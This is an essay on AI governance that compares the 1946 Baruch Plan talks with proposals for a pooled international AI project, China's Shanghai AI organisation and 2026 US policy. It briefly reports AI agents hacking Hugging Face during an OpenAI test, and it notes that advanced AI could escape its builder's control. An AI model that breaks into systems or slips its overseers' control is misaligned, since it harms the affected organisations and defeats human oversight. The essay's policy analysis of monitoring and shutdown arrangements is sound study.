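A pooled monopoly cannot last long if the leading state's main rival stays out and keeps building. Governments came closest to creating one in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic work. The Soviet Union had to decide whether to stop trying to catch up, and China would face a similar decision about AI.

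### One owner for the dangerous plants

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, set up a committee led by his deputy Dean Acheson and by David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The committee gave the work to consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who finished their report in March. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call that report the most detailed American proposal of the period.

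The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, so inspectors at a government's plant would have to prove that the government was diverting some of the output to weapons. If no government could legally run such a plant, inspectors would only have to find one.

The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own and run all mining, refining and production of atomic fuel, and do its own research, including on weapons. Governments could still operate power stations under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, with an added isotope that was supposed to make it useless for bombs.

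Denaturing was speculative and never worked as the consultants hoped. They admitted in their report that a country might find a way around it, and that people would have to keep reconsidering the line between safe and dangerous work. Compute thresholds have the same weakness.

The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse, in which each government would probably seize whatever was on its territory. They wanted to spread the reactors and other plants in a "strategic balance among nations" so that no country would gain much more than its rivals. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" has no such balance with China, because all of its data centres would be in founding countries.

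The United States would have transferred its plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge to the Authority in stages. It would not have stopped its atomic work before the Authority existed. The report left open whether the Authority would destroy the finished bombs or keep them, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, because Americans disagreed about the answer.

### What Baruch changed

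President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote parts of it before presenting it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a different plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
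|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns them, but private companies may keep mines and refineries | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | Fate left open | The United States keeps them until controls work | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
| Punishment | No special penalties | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes violations under its own laws |
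| Security Council veto | Not a main issue | Permanent members may not use it to protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. His plan was still a pooled monopoly, although the common body would have owned less. Gromyko's plan was closer to a universal prohibition, since it would have banned the weapons and created no common owner.

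### The Soviet objections

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, attacked the Baruch Plan in the UN General Assembly on 29 October 1946, and Gromyko made a fuller case against it in the Security Council on 5 March 1947.

Gromyko objected that the control body could make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on the majority's goodwill. The membership of the Atomic Energy Commission shows why he expected this. Of its twelve members, only Poland was a Soviet ally. In a control body with the same membership, the other ten could always outvote the two of them by voting together. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, but Baruch wanted it to give up that veto in the cases where it might need it most.

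The order of steps also disadvantaged the Soviet Union, which would reveal its uranium at the beginning, while the United States would give up its bombs at the end. Molotov called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. He warned that if one side had atomic bombs, "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" might appear on the other.

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made much the same criticism. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process after the first stage without losing much.

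Gromyko regarded foreign ownership as a denial of sovereignty. The Authority would own plants inside the Soviet Union, and its inspectors could enter without the government's permission. A country that left an ordinary treaty would still have its factories, but under this plan they would belong to the Authority.

Gromyko also feared that the Authority could hold back Soviet industry. By deciding where to build reactors and how much fuel to make, it could leave a country short of power, and he would not give it control over the Soviet economy. The argument continued over production quotas. In November 1948, Soviet delegates were instructed in a draft directive to argue that quotas were useless unless governments also prohibited atomic weapons.

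### The American replies and the vote

Baruch's most systematic reply is in a text he gave the Commission on 5 December 1946. Gromyko sent a translation to Moscow (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*).

Baruch answered the Soviet demand that a ban come first by arguing that atomic production is the same for peaceful and military purposes until a late stage, so a ban without control over production could not protect the countries that obeyed it. He also argued that atomic energy was not a purely domestic matter, so control could not stop at a border. But he wanted the authority to interfere as little as possible in national economic plans. He said a state should not be able to use the veto to escape the consequences of breaking a treaty it had voluntarily signed.

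The text offers every UN member "equal rights and responsibilities", and the treaty would fix the stages in advance. These terms protect a state in a permanent minority less than they appear to. The Commission would decide when each stage was complete, so the ten members that were not Soviet allies could decide when the United States had to give up its bombs. Only the authority could do research on atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union would be outvoted there too if the authority's membership was similar to the Commission's.

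The veto took up much of the argument, though it probably mattered least. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the system would collapse and the other countries could go to war with or without a vote. Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to compromise.

The Soviet position moved somewhat during the autumn. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. A few weeks later Molotov proposed permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin approved this within two days, according to the historian David Holloway, who describes their cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

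At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Holloway must be right that it took place in the Commission, because twelve members took part and the Council had only eleven. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Council, and the plan went no further. In March 1947 the Council asked for another report. The Commission declared an impasse in May 1948 and stopped work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test.

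### Whether fairer terms would have helped

Baruch made the terms worse for the Soviet Union, and nobody put the original report to the Commission, so a plan with balanced facilities and no argument over the veto might have done better. But the evidence about what the two governments wanted suggests that it would still have failed.

Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch while offering a coherent alternative. Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling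 this forty years later, but his account fits Stalin's actions at the time.

American support was weak too. Many officials thought the United States needed the bomb to defend Europe, and expected the American monopoly to last for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, doubted that the Soviet Union had the industry or the uranium to catch up soon. Baruch and his advisers supported international control only if the United States did not have to compromise much. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement, and both governments were negotiating partly for propaganda.

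Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Better policymaking probably would not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed more of the Soviet Union than Stalin thought safe. They can imagine an agreement only if something much larger had changed, such as Stalin dying in 1945, the two sides having equal forces, or their leaders being far more afraid of an arms race.

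Unequal governance was therefore probably not the main cause. The Soviet Union's complaints about it were largely accurate, as were India's about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty years later, but both governments also wanted a bomb.

The order of steps is harder to separate from the security problem. When only one side has the weapon, no sequence treats both sides alike. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have had no protection against a secret Soviet programme. If the Soviet Union had opened its territory first, it would have had no protection against the United States changing its mind about disarming. Equal forces might have removed that difficulty, though a fairer voting rule would not have. This is a reason to think an AI agreement would be easier while the United States and China are fairly close than after one has pulled far ahead.

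This is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. They also list several ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Private companies build it, it is already useful throughout the economy, and inspectors would probably find it harder to track than uranium. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack gains little from more, whereas there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Most of these differences make a pooled monopoly harder to agree on. But they think today's great powers know more about each other than the two superpowers did in 1946, and that their interests are less completely opposed.

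### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and keeps AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". It mentions no power to license, inspect or forbid AI development, no joint laboratory and no voting rule. Without knowing the voting rule, nobody can calculate a member's power as they can for MacAskill's plan. But if the organisation only coordinates and trains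 people, its votes will matter much less than votes in a body that owns the world's most advanced AI.

Membership has grown quickly. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). States that missed the July ceremony could apparently still become founders. Founders get privileges in MacAskill's plan, but nothing in the Chinese summary suggests that founders of the Shanghai body get any.

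China became the first country to approve the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organisation when its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government has accepted it too. Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reports that the Russian foreign ministry will notify the Chinese government, which apparently collects the acceptances. China also proposed the organisation and hosts it, and these roles may give it considerable influence under any voting rule.

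The body is outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. The day after the ceremony, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A thousand places a year is a modest benefit for so many countries. But members do not appear to give up anything in return, whereas under a pooled monopoly they would have to stop developing advanced AI themselves.

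The foreign ministry says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South. Because China already has an international AI body of its own, it does not need to join an American one to show that it favours cooperation. This does not establish that China would refuse a stricter treaty.

### What Washington and the companies support

AI was a major subject at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises the week. On Monday, the UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Macron of France and Stubb of Finland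 asked for stronger controls. Donald Trump, however, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

The heads of three companies spoke to the Security Council on the Wednesday. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

None of these positions supports a pooled monopoly. A government can want AI under human control without wanting an international laboratory to build it, and companies subject to common tests would still develop their own AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also suggested limits on developers that do not require them to merge. Aguirre wants individual countries to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, keep unsafe ones out of their markets and halt the most dangerous work, including AI that improves itself.

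Six days after the companies spoke at the UN, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six American firms: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a committee of the company's board oversees all of it.

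The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text, governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord gives other countries no role. The auditors report to each company's board, so the Chinese government, like the British one, would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to publish.

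The United States offered to share control of atomic energy in 1946 on terms that suited it, but in 2026 its president has rejected international control of AI altogether. This weakens the argument that the United States needs 52 per cent of the votes to make a common body feasible, because a president who rejects every international scheme also rejects those that would give him a majority. American policy may change with the next president or after a serious accident, but until then the other founders would get nothing in return for offering the extra votes.

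### Membership for China without founder status

As an ordinary member of Intelsat for AGI, China could buy some of the 23 per cent of equity on sale to later investors, but it would have none of the founders' special rights. The Soviet objection about a hostile majority would apply almost unchanged, because the United States would have most of the votes and the other eight founders are its allies or intelligence partners. If China bought the whole 23 per cent, the share for countries in good standing carried no votes, and the other eight founders held equal stakes, China would have about 26 per cent of the votes. The United States and any five other founders would have 68 per cent, enough to pass a major decision. They would also satisfy the rule in MacAskill's main text that six of the nine founders must agree.

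Every decision would need the votes of those six founders, and their votes would be enough to pass it without China. China would therefore have zero voting power on both major and ordinary decisions, although it would have paid about a quarter of the project's cost.

China has no useful vote because of the founders' rule. Without it, China would have some power, because the United States could use Chinese votes to replace those of reluctant allies, and four founders could block a decision if China joined them. That rule is also the one that best protects the other founders from the United States.

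China would first have to stop its largest training runs and let others verify that it had. It would then depend on a project whose machines were all in the United States and allied countries. If the project broke down, the founders would have the data centres and China would have a legal claim to some of the profits.

Gromyko objected to foreign ownership of plants on Soviet soil, whereas China would object to having no plants. The consultants of 1946 were willing to put some of the Authority's facilities in a rival's territory for this reason. Doing the same with AI would put chips where China could seize them, and being able to do so would give China some protection. American officials would probably regard this as an unacceptable risk.

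China might also fear for its development, as the Soviet Union did. The United States could apparently tighten the compute threshold for Chinese companies on its own, whether or not China joined.

The offer has attractions for China, which as a member could buy advanced chips and would get a share of the profits. If the project cost $1 trillion and eventually returned $10 trillion, a member with a 23 per cent share would gain about $2 trillion, net of its contribution. A government that saw AI mainly as an economic matter might accept, but one that expected AI to decide the balance of military power would be unlikely to accept money in exchange for depending on its main rival.

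If China joined as a tenth founder, the others could still outvote it. Its physical rights would matter more than its vote. China would share control of the shutdown switches, hold part of the key to the model weights, and might host some of the computers. If the switches worked, China could stop the United States from running the project's machines alone. The *Harnessing AI* proposal would suspend each superpower's participation until the other joins, so neither has to go first.

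China might refuse to join even if it were offered founder status. If it believed it could soon build AGI itself, it could reject any shared project, as Stalin probably would have. It could also support a rival body, much as the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up Intersputnik in 1971. The Shanghai organisation could perhaps grow into such a body, although it has not announced a laboratory. Better terms are most likely to matter if China is unsure whether it can keep up, or fears the race itself.

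Fear may deter states from building advanced AI more than it deterred them from building the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Stalin did not appear to fear atomic weapons or an arms race. The bomb also posed little risk to the government that built it, whereas advanced AI could escape its builder's control. If American and Chinese leaders both came to believe that it could, each would have a reason to stop that did not depend on trusting the other.

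The United States and China might prefer to ban the technology rather than share it, at least at first. A ban would still need inspectors, as Baruch argued. But China would not have to trust a board with an American majority to run the most powerful AI, and the United States would not have to put any of its chips in China.
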